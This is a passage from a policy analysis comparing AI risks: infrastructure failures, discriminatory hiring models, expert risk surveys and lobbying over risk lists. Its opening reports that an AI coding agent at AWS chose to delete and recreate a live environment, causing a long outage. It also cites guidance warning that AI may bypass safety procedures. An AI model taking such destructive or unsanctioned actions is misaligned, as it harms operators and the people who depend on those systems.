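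The most disputed case occurred at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business. In February 2026, the Financial Times reported that engineers had let Kiro, an AI coding agent, change a system in mid-December. According to The Standard, the agent decided to "delete and recreate the environment", which interrupted the system for 13 hours. The Decoder reports that the Financial Times relied on four unnamed people, and that Amazon employees also described a second incident involving another AI tool.

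Amazon blamed user error, "specifically misconfigured access controls". It said the interruption was brief and affected only a tool for tracking spending, in one of its 39 regions. It also called the claim of a second AWS incident "entirely false".

These accounts of the December incident conflict less than Amazon suggests in its reply. Bad access settings may have made the deletion possible, and the agent may still have chosen to delete the system. Amazon argues that the same problem could occur with any tool or with a manual change, but an engineer with the same access might not have deleted the system. The company now requires a second person to review access to live systems, which is a sensible precaution on either account.

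Incident databases can also present disputed press reports as fact. The OECD database entry *Amazon AWS Outages Linked to Autonomous AI Coding Tool* (2026) records at least two outages and says that Kiro made "unauthorized changes", although the newspaper's sources said engineers had allowed them. AI software wrote the summary, and the OECD warns readers not to treat the database as its official view. Anyone who counted AI accidents from such entries would record one disputed incident and one that Amazon denies as two confirmed cases.

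A second dispute, about Amazon's shopping site, followed in March. *2 Ways to Correct the Financial Times at AWS (So Far)* (Quinn, 2026) dates Amazon's public replies to about February 20 and March 11. In the March reply, Amazon denied that AI-written code had caused any of several recent outages. But it confirmed that before one of them, an engineer had followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki.

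Amazon still described the cause as "unrelated to AI", because its systems had let one team's error spread further than it should have. That flaw and the AI's bad advice were both part of the cause.

None of the failures in which AI played a confirmed part did nearly as much damage as the CrowdStrike outage. For now, the case for taking this risk seriously depends more on how failures could spread than on the harm AI has already caused.

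### What officials have assessed

US officials recognised this kind of failure early. In December 2023, the cybersecurity agency CISA, part of the Department of Homeland Security, issued guidance listing "failures in AI design and implementation" alongside attacks that use AI and attacks on AI systems. *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a report by GAO, the US Congress's audit office, defines these failures as deficiencies in how people plan, build or run AI that cause malfunctions harmful to infrastructure. The department used the same three categories in a voluntary framework in late 2024, according to Security Today's *DHS Releases Framework for Safe, Secure Deployment of AI in Critical Infrastructure* (2024).

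By January 2024, nine federal agencies had written AI risk assessments for 16 infrastructure sectors and one subsector. GAO found that all 17 assessments described how the sector used or might use AI, but only one gave the likelihood of the risks it identified. None measured both the likelihood and the severity of harm, so they did not establish how large the risks were. The agencies had 90 days to do the work, and the Department of Homeland Security's instructions were incomplete. President Biden's executive order had required new assessments every year, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025, the month the second round was due.

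In December 2025, CISA and agencies from six allied countries published nonbinding guidance for operators, *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. Operational technology means the equipment (such as pumps and valves) and software that control physical processes. CISA warns that a model of such a process can drift over time. For example, a model that learned how a new pump behaves may misjudge the flow once the pump has worn down. CISA also warns that AI may bypass safety procedures. Neither failure requires an attacker, although the guidance comes from cybersecurity agencies.

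Financial authorities have paid more attention to shared dependence. In November 2024, the Financial Stability Board, which brings together central banks, finance ministries and regulators, warned about reliance on a few AI suppliers and about models that lead many firms to trade alike. The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee said in April 2025 that a shared weakness in widely used models could cause many firms to misjudge risk at once. If 40 banks used models that underestimated defaults on the same type of loan, each might look sound on its own until all of them lost money together. Both bodies described possible events, not a crisis that AI had already caused.

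### Whether sector regulators and courts are enough

The regulators that already oversee each industry should handle many of these risks. A water regulator knows how long a town can manage without its pumps, while an AI developer probably doesn't. The regulator can also require every utility to keep manual controls and practise using them, which helps no matter which software fails.

EU law already divides the work in roughly this way. The safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* applies to companies that provide the most advanced models "and not AI systems". Other parts of the AI Act will regulate AI used as a safety component in road traffic or in the supply of water, gas and electricity. If a frontier AI law also listed accidents, two authorities might examine the same failure, or each might assume the other had.

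Product liability gives companies another reason to be careful, because they may have to pay for harm caused by a defective product. This applies even if nobody listed the risk in advance. But contracts can limit what business customers recover. Delta Air Lines sued CrowdStrike over losses of about $500 million, and CrowdStrike argued that their contract capped its liability. In May 2025, a Georgia judge let most of Delta's claims proceed. The EU's new product liability directive covers software, but it compensates only individuals, for injuries, damaged property and lost data, so an airline couldn't use it to recover lost revenue.

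The main objection to sector regulation is that a sector regulator usually can't inspect a model that many sectors share. If hospitals, electricity networks and banks all use one model, a health regulator might discover that it sometimes misplaces decimal points in scanned documents, but not know that the electricity networks use it too. The regulator probably has no power to examine the developer's training data or order a correction, so the networks may learn of the flaw only when it affects them. GAO's findings also suggest that some sector agencies would struggle to assess the model even with access to it.

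Legislators can give regulators this access, and the EU has begun to do so in finance. Since January 2025, its Digital Operational Resilience Act has allowed financial supervisors to designate critical technology suppliers and inspect them directly. The first list, published that November, had 19 suppliers, including the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Other sectors could copy this, but a dozen inspectors might then question a developer about the same model. It would be more efficient for one authority to examine the model and share its findings with the others.

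Sector regulators could then keep responsibility for backup systems and staff training, while a frontier AI law dealt with what only developers can do. It could require them to warn operators of critical services before changing a model, release changes in stages, keep the previous version available for a few months, and alert customers in every sector when they find a serious recurring error. Keeping the previous version available would sometimes conflict with security, because an old version may have a weakness attackers already know about. The law would need an exception for urgent fixes, and the CrowdStrike update, which was meant to help detect new methods of attack, might well have qualified for it.

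## Assessing large-scale discrimination

Discriminatory software is harder to notice than software that crashes. If a hospital's recruitment software gives older applicants slightly lower scores, everything keeps running and each rejection looks ordinary. Discrimination becomes large-scale when many employers, lenders or public agencies rely on the same model, because they may all reject someone the model underrates. Researchers call this shared reliance an algorithmic monoculture. As *Algorithmic Pluralism* (2023) points out, one cause is that few organisations can afford to build their own systems.

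### How one model can close every door

Suppose 1,000 people apply to the same ten employers, and each employer interviews 200 of them. If the employers screen independently, an applicant has an 80% chance of rejection each time, so the chance of being rejected by all ten is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. If all ten use one model in the same way, the 200 people it ranks highest get ten interviews each and the other 800 get none.

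If only one of the ten employers used a model that rejects everyone over 50, an older applicant's chance of getting no interview would rise from about 11% to 13%. If all ten used it, the chance would be 100%.

Buying from different suppliers helps less than this example suggests. Kim and colleagues, who showed that models often make the same mistakes, also had 20 language models rate 60 CVs against 30 job descriptions. They then simulated employers that each picked a model at random and interviewed the top quarter of applicants. With 20 employers, about 20% of applicants got no interview, compared with about 0.3% if the employers had decided independently. Some of these rejections are legitimate, since good screeners should agree that certain people don't suit a job.

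*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) studied real decisions by one supplier, pymetrics, which scored applicants on how they played online games. The data cover about 4.2 million applications to 156 employers between 2018 and 2022. Of the people who applied for ten positions, 4% received a negative recommendation every time, more than independent decisions would produce. The researchers found no such excess in an earlier field experiment, in which economists sent 83,000 invented applications to 108 large US firms.

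The pymetrics data also show how averages can hide discrimination. US regulators may investigate when one group's success rate is less than four fifths of the most successful group's and the difference is statistically significant. Overall, pymetrics recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of white ones, a ratio of 0.90, which passes this test. But when Bommasani and colleagues examined each position separately, about 11% of positions failed the test for Black applicants, and those positions received about 26% of Black applicants' applications.

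The study has important limits. The researchers couldn't tell how well the rejected applicants would have done the jobs, and most applicants hadn't stated their race. Even the least successful person in a simulated sample of 939 would have received a positive recommendation from 52 of 495 models, but few people apply for hundreds of jobs.

Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, think people exaggerate the danger of employers sharing a model. If there are ten jobs, ten people will get them whether or not the employers share a model, so sharing changes who goes without work but not how many people do. They add that discrimination may be easier to find and correct in one model than in ten.

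Their first point is right for a fixed number of jobs, but not for benefits. An agency can pay everyone who qualifies, so if its model wrongly rejects 10,000 people, nobody else receives the money. The second point depends on someone having access to the model and a reason to examine it. Variety protects people only if different models have different biases, which audits can test.

### Audits of language models in hiring

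The usual audit compares applications that differ only in the applicant's name. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) tested 14 language models this way, using about 6,000 real US job adverts and 24,024 pairs of invented candidates. The candidates in each pair had the same education and work history, but one had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively white one. The models had to answer yes or no on whether to offer a phone interview.

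GPT-3.5-turbo, the only model from 2023, approved white names 2.12 percentage points more often than Black names. The field experiment at 108 firms had found a gap of 1.6 points. Of the 13 later models, nine favoured Black names, by up to 3.01 points, and four showed no clear difference. Most later models also favoured women over men, by up to 5.8 points. OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini, from March 2026, showed no significant racial or gender gap.

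These results suggest that developers can change a model's bias, although a single model from 2023 is weak evidence of how earlier models behaved. A gap in favour of Black or female applicants is still unequal treatment. Most of the later models also show a gap in the same direction, so an employer that changes supplier may keep the same bias.

The pattern for age is less encouraging. *Monocultural Biases* (Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona, 2026) tested ten open models, each in a base version trained only to predict text and a post-trained version that the developer had trained further to make it more useful. The models chose between two candidates for jobs in 76 occupations. The researchers changed one candidate's name and graduation year to suggest a different race, sex or age, and collected 121,600 decisions from each version.

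Post-training made the models better at matching people's skills to the job. It also made them 3.6% less likely to choose older applicants, and eight of the ten models shifted in that direction. The share of candidates that all the models rejected rose from 5.6% to 17.3%. Among the post-trained models, that share ranged from 12.2% to 21.7% depending on the candidate's apparent race, sex and age.

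Better agreement about who is qualified probably explains much of the overall rise, but it doesn't explain the differences between groups, because the researchers gave the same candidate each identity in turn. In the one family of models whose intermediate versions they could test, the age bias appeared when the developer trained the model on example answers. An employer who buys such a model didn't cause the bias and may be unable to remove it.

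Neither audit tested the most powerful models of 2026. Bone and colleagues used only models that fit on a single chip, and many of those in the other audit were smaller, cheaper versions. Employers who screen thousands of CVs may well choose cheap models too, so the audits are relevant to hiring, though they are weak evidence about the most powerful models.

### Prejudice against dialects

A model can also infer someone's background from how they write. *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* (Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues, 2024) tested language models on statements in African American English and in Standard American English, without mentioning race. The models assigned speakers of African American English to less prestigious jobs. In invented murder cases, they chose the death penalty more often when the defendant's statement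 was in that dialect.

Larger models were no less prejudiced in these tests. Training with human feedback, which developers use to make models more helpful and less offensive, widened the gap between what models expressed when race was stated and what they inferred from dialect. An audit that asked a model about Black people could therefore have missed the problem.

Two retests found that the prejudice persists in newer models. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues, 2026) used 2,019 pairs of tweets with the same meaning in the two dialects. Three models rated the tweets from 1 to 5 on traits such as intelligence, politeness and laziness. All three rated the African American English versions less favourably, and the gap generally grew when the models saw both versions together. For DeepSeek-V3, the average effect was about 52%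 larger. Recruiters who draw up a shortlist also compare people side by side, so tests that rate one person at a time may underestimate the bias. But tweets are very different from job applications, and side-by-side comparison didn't consistently increase the bias in other versions of Meta's Llama model.

*From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions* (Abdullah and Orji, 2026) measured how likely each of ten open models was to describe a possible tenant, neighbour or roommate with words such as "reliable" or "lazy". Negative words were generally more likely after statements in African American English or Nigerian Pidgin than after the same statements in Standard American English. The effects were small, and only modestly larger than those of varying a preference for red or blue instead of dialect. Some opposite words both became more likely, such as "loud" and "quiet" for speakers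 of Nigerian Pidgin.

The retests measured ratings and word probabilities, whereas Hofmann and colleagues asked models for decisions about jobs and criminal sentences. The retests are good evidence that newer models still associate dialect with character, but weak evidence of how many people would lose a job or a home as a result.

### Two benefit scandals

The most serious documented harms come from public administration. From the mid-2000s until 2019, the Dutch tax authority wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud. Many had to repay a whole year's benefit over a small error, and some lost their homes. From 2013, the authority used a machine-learning model to score applications for risk, and staff investigated those with high scores. For several years, the score depended partly on whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. The Dutch data protection authority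 later found this use of nationality unlawful and discriminatory, and the government resigned over the scandal in January 2021.

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, looked for benefit overpayments without using machine learning. It took a person's yearly income from tax records, spread it evenly over 26 fortnights and treated any mismatch with what the person had reported as a possible overpayment. A student who earned A$26,000 in six months and then claimed benefits for the next six would appear to have earned A$1,000 every fortnight, including those without work. The government unlawfully claimed about A$1.7 billion from some 433,000 people and collected about A$750 million of it. A royal commission later heard from the mothers of two young men who had killed themselves after learning of their debts.

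Neither system was a frontier model, and neither caused the harm alone. Dutch law and the officials who enforced it made the repayments severe, and some of the accusations came from investigations that didn't depend on the risk score. Robodebt is also a weaker example of discrimination, since its formula penalised irregular earnings rather than race or nationality. Both cases still show what can happen when an agency applies one flawed method to a whole population and expects people to prove it wrong.

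SB 53 would not cover either harm, even if a frontier model had caused it, because wrongly flagging a family for fraud and miscalculating a debt aren't on the law's list of conduct. Robodebt would be excluded even though its claims came to more than US$1 billion.

### Whether the harm is reversible

One argument against listing discrimination is that society can recover from it, using remedies that aren't possible for victims of an engineered pandemic. A developer can retrain a biased model, an employer can stop using it, and a court can award compensation. The Dutch and Australian governments ended the practices and set up schemes to repay people.

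This argument works well for institutions but less well for victims. Repaying a debt doesn't restore a home that a family lost eight years earlier. Bommasani and colleagues cite evidence that long unemployment makes later interviews less likely, so a rejected applicant can continue to suffer after the employer has replaced the model. Someone also has to notice the problem before it can be corrected. Robodebt ran for about four years even though its victims received letters stating how much they supposedly owed, while job applicants usually learn only that an employer chose someone else.

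### Whether other laws already cover it

In March 2025, the third draft of the EU Code moved discrimination from the compulsory list to an optional one. The drafters said that other laws dealt better with such risks. The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a digital rights group, disputed this in a brief that month. CDT's *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) examines the laws the drafters had in mind:

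| EU law | What it requires | Gap for a biased general-purpose model |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act rules on high-risk systems | Companies that sell such systems must manage risks to fundamental rights | The duty covers only risks the seller can reasonably reduce through its own system |
| General Data Protection Regulation | Organisations must protect people's personal data | Regulators decide case by case whether a model itself falls under the law |
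| Digital Services Act | Very large platforms must assess risks to rights | Only platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly EU users qualify |
| Digital Markets Act | Designated "gatekeeper" companies must follow competition rules | The law contains no duty to assess risks to rights |

The gap in the first row matters most for hiring. Suppose a company builds recruitment software on a frontier model that underrates older applicants. The AI Act treats recruitment software as high-risk, so the company has to manage the risk, but it can't retrain a model it doesn't own and may not know about the bias. CDT complained that the draft Code let developers withhold their measures for detecting bias from the companies that build on their models. Bommasani and colleagues expected the high-risk rules to apply from August 2026, but according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital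 Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), legislators have since postponed the first of them to December 2027.

The brief is less convincing as a survey of the law, because it hardly discusses ordinary equality law, which is the most direct protection. EU directives prohibit employers from discriminating by race, sex, age, disability, religion or sexual orientation, whatever software they use. Data protection law also has more force against users than the table suggests. In 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that if lenders rely heavily on a credit score, the score itself can count as an automated decision, which the law restricts.

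US anti-discrimination law has begun to reach software suppliers. Gao and colleagues report that in June 2026 a federal judge in California ruled that Workday must face class-action claims that its screening software discriminated against Black, female and older applicants. Workday denies discriminating. The first plaintiff, who said he had applied unsuccessfully for more than 100 jobs through Workday's customers, sued in February 2023. The case may produce a remedy, but after more than three years no court has decided whether the software discriminated.

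A small bias at many employers can also escape the usual tests. Suppose each employer interviews 24% of younger applicants but only 20% of equally qualified older ones. The ratio is 0.83, so every employer passes the four-fifths test, even though the same people lose out each time. Enforcement also depends on politics. A 2025 order by President Trump challenged the doctrine that a neutral-looking practice can be unlawful because it disadvantages a group, and most claims about biased software rely on that doctrine.

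Existing law therefore covers the employer's decision fairly well but the developer's training rather poorly. A narrower duty could address this gap without adding discrimination to a list of catastrophic risks. It could require developers to test for common biases and give the results to companies that build on the model, which would help those companies meet their existing duties.

### Whether advanced models make it worse

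The remaining argument against listing discrimination is that it isn't specific to the most advanced models, and the EU's capability test requires that a risk be. The evidence largely supports this argument. Pymetrics used simple models, the Dutch tax authority used an older kind of machine learning, and Robodebt used arithmetic. Discrimination therefore fails the test if the test excludes any risk that a weaker system can also cause.

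CDT objects to the test itself. The AI Act includes harmful bias and discrimination among systemic risks, which it describes as growing with a model's reach as well as its capabilities. The Act already limits these duties to models with systemic risk, so CDT sees no reason for a second test that excludes harms caused by wide use. *Human Rights are Universal, Not Optional* (Lazaro Cabrera, Caroli and Harris, 2025) makes the same argument and points out that, under the G7's Hiroshima code of conduct for advanced AI, developers should address bias and discrimination. The article isn't independent of the brief, because Lazaro Cabrera works for CDT's European office. Caroli helped write the AI Act as a parliamentary staffer, which gives her account of its purpose some weight.

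The point about reach is sound, but it doesn't fully justify placing the duty on frontier developers. A simple model that screens applicants for 156 employers has considerable reach but falls outside the Code. If reach is what matters, legislators might do better to regulate any supplier whose software screens more than, say, a million applicants a year.

Frontier developers have a reach that a recruitment company lacks, because the same general-purpose model can screen job applicants, assess tenants and summarise benefit claims. One bias could therefore affect the same person in several parts of life. The audit of age bias also suggests that developers can introduce bias through their own training. These are better reasons to regulate developers than the claim that discrimination requires an advanced model.

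CDT also argues that the risk does come from advanced capabilities, because a larger model can become more prejudiced against African American English even as it understands the dialect better. Its evidence is the work by Hofmann and colleagues, which is now more than two years old. The newer studies neither confirm nor refute this finding. DeepSeek-V3 is far larger than Llama-3.1-8B and showed stronger bias in side-by-side comparisons, but the models come from different developers and differ in many ways besides size. In the hiring audit, the smaller of two Llama models had the larger racial gap, which favoured Black names. A proper test would compare several sizes of otherwise similar models, including current frontier models, on realistic decisions.

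### The difference between systemic and catastrophic

Much of this disagreement comes from using two different standards. In the AI Act, "systemic" mainly concerns how far a harm can spread, through a model's reach and through the products that depend on it. A model that slightly lowers older people's chances of being hired by thousands of employers can therefore be systemic without killing anyone. In SB 53, "catastrophic" concerns how much harm one incident does, which can include an attack that kills 51 people in a subway station, even if the harm spreads no further.

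CDT claims that discrimination is systemic. That claim neither implies nor requires that biased hiring is as bad as a nerve agent attack. Biased hiring kills far fewer people, which is a reason to leave it out of California's definition, but not out of a European list that covers risks to fundamental rights. The better objections to including it in the European list are the capability test and the overlap with other laws.

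Discrimination could still become catastrophic. If one model controlled access to work, credit, housing and benefits, a group it underrated could lose all of them at once. If a government also blocked appeals, people might have no lawful way to recover them. That would resemble persecution more than biased hiring, and no known use of a frontier model comes close to that level of harm. A catastrophic-risk law would need a different severity threshold to cover it, based on how many people wrongly lost their income or housing and for how long.

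## Comparing the size of listed and omitted risks

A list of catastrophic risks has limited room, so whoever drafts it will want to know whether the omitted risks are as large as the listed ones. The usual way to compare risks is to multiply how likely each harm is by how bad it would be. For most catastrophic AI risks, nobody has observed either quantity, so the comparison relies on experts' judgements and records of much smaller incidents.

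### An expected-harm calculation

Suppose AI-assisted bioterrorism, a listed risk, has a 0.1% chance each year of killing one million people, and accidents in AI-run infrastructure, an omitted risk, have a 5% chance each year of killing 10,000. The expected deaths per year are 1,000 for bioterrorism (0.001 × 1,000,000) and 500 for accidents (0.05 × 10,000), so the listed risk is twice as large. If the chance of an accident were 15%, the expected deaths from accidents would be 1,500 a year, and the omitted risk would be larger.

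These figures are invented, and nobody knows the real probabilities to within a factor of three. The calculation still shows what a ranking depends on. In this example, an attack kills 100 times as many people as an accident, so accidents are the larger risk only if they are more than 100 times as likely.

### What incident databases count

The AI Incident Database, a public collection based largely on news reports, recorded 233 incidents in 2024, 56% more than in 2023, according to Stanford University's AI Index. An entry may be a fake video of a politician or a fatal crash. Ranking risks by the number of entries would put deepfakes far above engineered pandemics, because people make deepfakes every day and nobody is known to have caused a pandemic with AI's help.

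In the example, the chance of going ten years without the bioterrorist attack is 99%, and the chance of going ten years without the accident is about 60%, so the most likely result in both cases is no event. Ten years without an event rules out only yearly chances above about 26%, at the usual 95% confidence level. Even this limit assumes that the risk stayed constant, although today's models can do far more than those of ten years ago.

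Financial losses are easier to track. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) cites FBI figures showing that losses from cyber-enabled crime rose from $10.3 billion in 2022 to nearly $21 billion in 2025. These figures include crimes committed without AI. Many of the institute's forecasters expected AI-enabled deception, such as deepfakes and personalised scams, to be a main cause of future losses. So even these figures may measure fraud more than the sophisticated attacks that the standard list covers.

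### Rating 24 risks on one scale

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the study of 272 experts, provides the most direct comparison. It used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and revise their answers. Over three rounds in late 2025, the experts rated 24 risks, both listed and omitted. For each risk in their own field, they divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, according to how likely they thought each level was over the next five years. They did this once assuming no new safeguards and once assuming pragmatic, cost-effective ones.

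| Risk as rated | Nearest item on the standard list | Average chance of catastrophe by 2030 | With pragmatic safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | Several | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | CBRN weapons and cyber offence | 21.0% | 12% |
| Power centralisation | None | 18.0% | 11% |
| Misalignment | Loss of control | About 17% | 9% |
| Competitive dynamics | None | 16.6% | 7% |

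On these figures, power centralisation is nearly as large a risk as weapons and cyberattacks. The 95% confidence intervals overlap (12.1% to 24.8% for power centralisation and 15.1% to 27.5% for weapons and cyberattacks), so the study can't show which is larger. Inequality and unemployment, a category close to the economic part of gradual disempowerment, still had an 11% chance of catastrophe with safeguards. Every risk, including discrimination and loss of privacy, had at least a 5% chance.

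Those percentages depend heavily on the scale. An outcome counted as catastrophic if it killed more than a million people or cost more than $100 billion. MIT FutureTech, the research group behind the study, told experts to use the highest level that any type of harm reached, so a risk could be rated catastrophic on cost alone. The US Department of Transportation values preventing one death at more than $13 million, and at that rate $100 billion is equivalent to fewer than 8,000 deaths.

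Two experts assessed the harm from discrimination differently. One thought it would be extremely difficult to keep losses from biased decisions below $20 billion a year, or $100 billion over five years. The other considered people shut out of jobs, housing and health care, and gave a 70% probability to "substantial" harm, 30% to "severe" and 0% to "catastrophic".

The scale's threshold for catastrophic political harm may be too high. It classed an authoritarian takeover as severe, level with up to a million deaths, and reserved "catastrophic" for global democratic collapse or authoritarian lock-in. The researchers acknowledge that lock-in might be closer in harm to 100 million deaths than to one million. If so, the similar percentages understate the risk from power concentration. But the category also covers inequality, so some experts may not have been rating the danger of a coup.

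A drafter also needs to know how much a rule would reduce each risk. When experts assumed safeguards were in place, their estimate was nine percentage points lower for weapons and cyberattacks and seven points lower for power centralisation. This is weak evidence that regulation would help with both, because the study didn't specify the safeguards and each expert may have imagined different ones.

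### Forecasts of smaller and larger disasters

In May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked AI experts, superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions) and members of the public how likely it was that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. The median expert said 62%, the median superforecaster 70% and the public 35%.

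Forecasters most often expected such an event to come from AI errors in critical infrastructure or from cyberattacks. Military systems came next, followed by transport accidents and people deliberately using AI as a weapon. This is good evidence for treating infrastructure accidents as seriously as listed risks at a threshold of about 50 deaths, close to California's. It doesn't show that the two are comparable at a million deaths. A grid failure could plausibly kill dozens of people, but it would have to be extraordinarily widespread and long to kill a million, whereas a pandemic could do so by spreading.

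These forecasts are hard to reconcile with the Delphi results. The institute's experts gave a 25% chance that such an event, if it happens at all, will happen by 2031. Multiplied by their 62%, this implies a chance of roughly 16% by then. The Delphi experts gave a higher chance, 21%, to a catastrophe by 2030 from weapons and cyberattacks alone, even though their threshold for deaths was a million. Multiplying medians is only a rough method, and the Delphi scale included harms to rights and democracy, but at least one of the panels is probably fairly inaccurate. The Delphi researchers acknowledge that specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than superforecasters do.

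The institute also asked about catastrophes that kill more than 10% of the world's population. The median expert put the chance of an AI-related catastrophe of this size by 2030 at 0.08% if AI progresses slowly and 1% if it progresses rapidly. Under rapid progress, the median expert also gave a roughly 25% chance that at least two of the eight largest democratic economies will become authoritarian by 2040. That forecast covers backsliding from any cause, and there is no agreed way to compare it with a chance of mass death.

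The likelihood of each scenario matters because of the difference between slow and rapid progress, but that likelihood is disputed too. The institute reported that the average expert gave rapid progress by 2030 a 23% chance. In a discussion of *Introducing LEAP*, the post that announced the survey, a commenter argued that the institute had probably misreported the question the experts answered.

### Who answers and what they are asked

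The research group AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers since 2016. It published its latest round in September 2026, using answers from December 2024, according to Portfolio's Hungarian press report *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). The median researcher gave a 10% chance that AI will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, up from 5% in 2023.

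Answers to this question don't show whether respondents had listed or omitted risks in mind. A researcher who feared a model escaping control and one who feared gradual disempowerment could both have answered 10%. Wording also strongly affects the answers. Respondents gave machines an even chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042, but an even chance of automating every occupation only by 2098.

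Selection bias is another problem. AI Impacts invited people who had published at six leading venues, and only 10% replied. Worried researchers may have been more willing to answer, although Portfolio also notes that the sample probably has too few people from frontier companies, which now publish less. The Delphi study accepted experts who nominated themselves, and each rated only the risks in their own field. The 80 people who claimed expertise in power centralisation and the 84 who claimed expertise in weapons and cyberattacks may have chosen those fields because they were worried about them, so it is unclear which of the two estimates is more inflated.

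The choice of panel can also determine which risks rank highest. CFR, a US foreign policy think tank, surveyed 350 experts, whose main concerns were disruption to jobs, democratic backsliding and AI companies gaining power over their regulators. People at a meeting of AI safety leaders would probably answer differently. A commenter on *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* pointed out that people who worry mainly about present-day harms often call themselves AI ethicists and are unlikely to attend a summit on existential security.

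Many surveys ask how concerned people are, which is different from asking how likely a harm is. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, 73% of respondents thought that dangerous groups using AI to make tools such as engineered viruses deserved substantial or extreme concern, and the same share thought so about authoritarian rulers using AI to control their people. Someone could be equally concerned about both while thinking one far more likely and the other far worse. In the Delphi study, overreliance on AI ranked eighth when experts chose their top three concerns but twentieth by expected severity.

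Asking people to compare a risk with what they would tolerate creates a similar difficulty. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI and the Future of National Security* reports a survey of 111 national security professionals. Most put the risk of an AI-caused catastrophe at or above the level they would tolerate for the sake of global AI leadership, according to the institute's announcement, *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026). Someone who would tolerate a 1% risk and expects 2% gives the same answer as someone who would tolerate 20% and expects 30%, so the answers don't show how large respondents think the risk is.

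The surveys show that many informed people consider some omitted risks comparable to the listed ones, so a drafter can't justify leaving out power concentration by claiming that experts think it minor. But the surveys don't establish how likely any of these catastrophes is, and the differences between the highest-rated risks are too small to support a precise ranking.

### Freedom, irreversibility and overlap

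A coup that kills nobody adds nothing to a count of expected deaths. Suppose there is a 0.1% chance each year that a small group uses AI to seize a country of 50 million people and rules it for 20 years. That comes to a million expected person-years without political freedom for each year of risk.

Comparing this with deaths requires deciding how bad it is to live without political freedom. That is a moral judgment, so AI experts can't settle it. If each such year is as bad as losing 1% of a year of life, and a typical death takes away 40 years, the coup is equivalent to 250 expected deaths. At 10%, it is equivalent to 2,500, more than the bioterrorism in the first example.

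Irreversibility matters just as much. If the group and its successors ruled for 200 years instead of 20, the total harm would be ten times as high, even if the population stayed the same. An expected-harm calculation can include this only if someone estimates how long the harm will last.

Adding risks together causes a different problem, because one event can belong to several categories. An AI-assisted bioweapon, for example, could count under both weapons and dangerous capabilities. The Delphi experts gave 18 risks at least a 10% chance each of catastrophe. If those risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe by 2030 would be 85% or more. If one event accounted for all of them, the chance could be as low as 21.5%, the highest estimate for any single risk. The researchers didn't estimate the combined chance, and they warn against inferring one.

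Some categories of risk cause others. MIT Sloan describes competitive dynamics as a condition that can intensify other risks, since a company that fears falling behind its rivals may release a model too early. Listing competition as a separate risk might mean counting the same deaths twice, but leaving it out might omit the cause that a regulator could most usefully address.

### Priority for extreme risks

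Some people think extreme risks should take priority even when they are unlikely, partly because the expected death toll is so high. A catastrophe that killed a tenth of the world's population would kill more than 800 million people, so even the median expert's estimate of a 0.08% chance by 2030 implies more than 640,000 expected deaths. Few ordinary harms from AI come close to that. Society also usually makes technology safer by learning from accidents, as when people investigate a failed power grid and rebuild it, but nobody could learn from human extinction. Extinction would also prevent all later generations from existing.

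The result depends on a tiny probability that nobody can check. If the chance were 0.0008% instead of 0.08%, the expected deaths would fall to about 6,400, and no available evidence clearly shows which figure is right. If drafters accepted every such estimate, anyone could get a risk onto the list by describing a terrible enough outcome. Drafters could reasonably guard against this by asking for a credible, step-by-step account of how the catastrophe would happen.

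This argument supports only part of the standard list. It applies well to engineered pandemics and loss of control, but many cyberattacks that would meet California's threshold are neither extreme nor irreversible. It also applies to some omitted risks, such as a dictatorship that nobody could remove, which might last for generations. It barely applies to large-scale discrimination in its present forms. Someone who gives priority to extreme risks should therefore choose them by how bad and how lasting the outcome could be.

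### Harms that persist

The opposing argument is that comparisons undercount harms that continue year after year. The hypothetical triage software caused 400 deaths a year in 300 hospitals. If it spread to 1,500 hospitals, it would cause 2,000 deaths a year, twice the expected toll of the bioterrorism in the first example.

Experts may also find sudden harms easier to imagine. The Delphi researchers suspect that their severity levels were easier to picture for security threats than for gradual social change, and their survey excluded harms that would take more than five years to develop. Chin (2025) points out in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* that researchers often neglect second-order effects, such as the political instability that might follow mass unemployment. A survey that rates unemployment and political collapse separately may not count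 this harm under either one.

A persistent harm gives people more chances to notice and stop it, so multiplying this year's deaths by 20 would probably overstate the total. A fair count must also include the benefits. If nurses working without the software would have made mistakes that killed 2,500 patients a year, the software would have saved 500 lives a year, and the 2,000 deaths would be a reason to improve it but not to withdraw it.

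## Checking whether industry preference shaped the list

Experts rated several omitted risks about as highly as listed ones, so severity doesn't fully explain the standard list. Critics say that companies bound by the rules persuaded drafters to leave out risks the companies would rather not assess. The best-documented case is large-scale discrimination, which the EU's drafters took off the compulsory list in March 2025. Google and Microsoft had asked them to remove it.

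### What would count as evidence

Companies lobby on nearly every rule that affects them, so evidence that they lobbied doesn't show that it worked. A persuasive case needs a document in which a company asks for a particular change, a later text that makes the change, and no better explanation for it. Ruling out other explanations is the hardest part, because a drafter who deletes an item a month after a company complains may have given in, but she may also have found the complaint convincing or already decided to delete the item before reading it.

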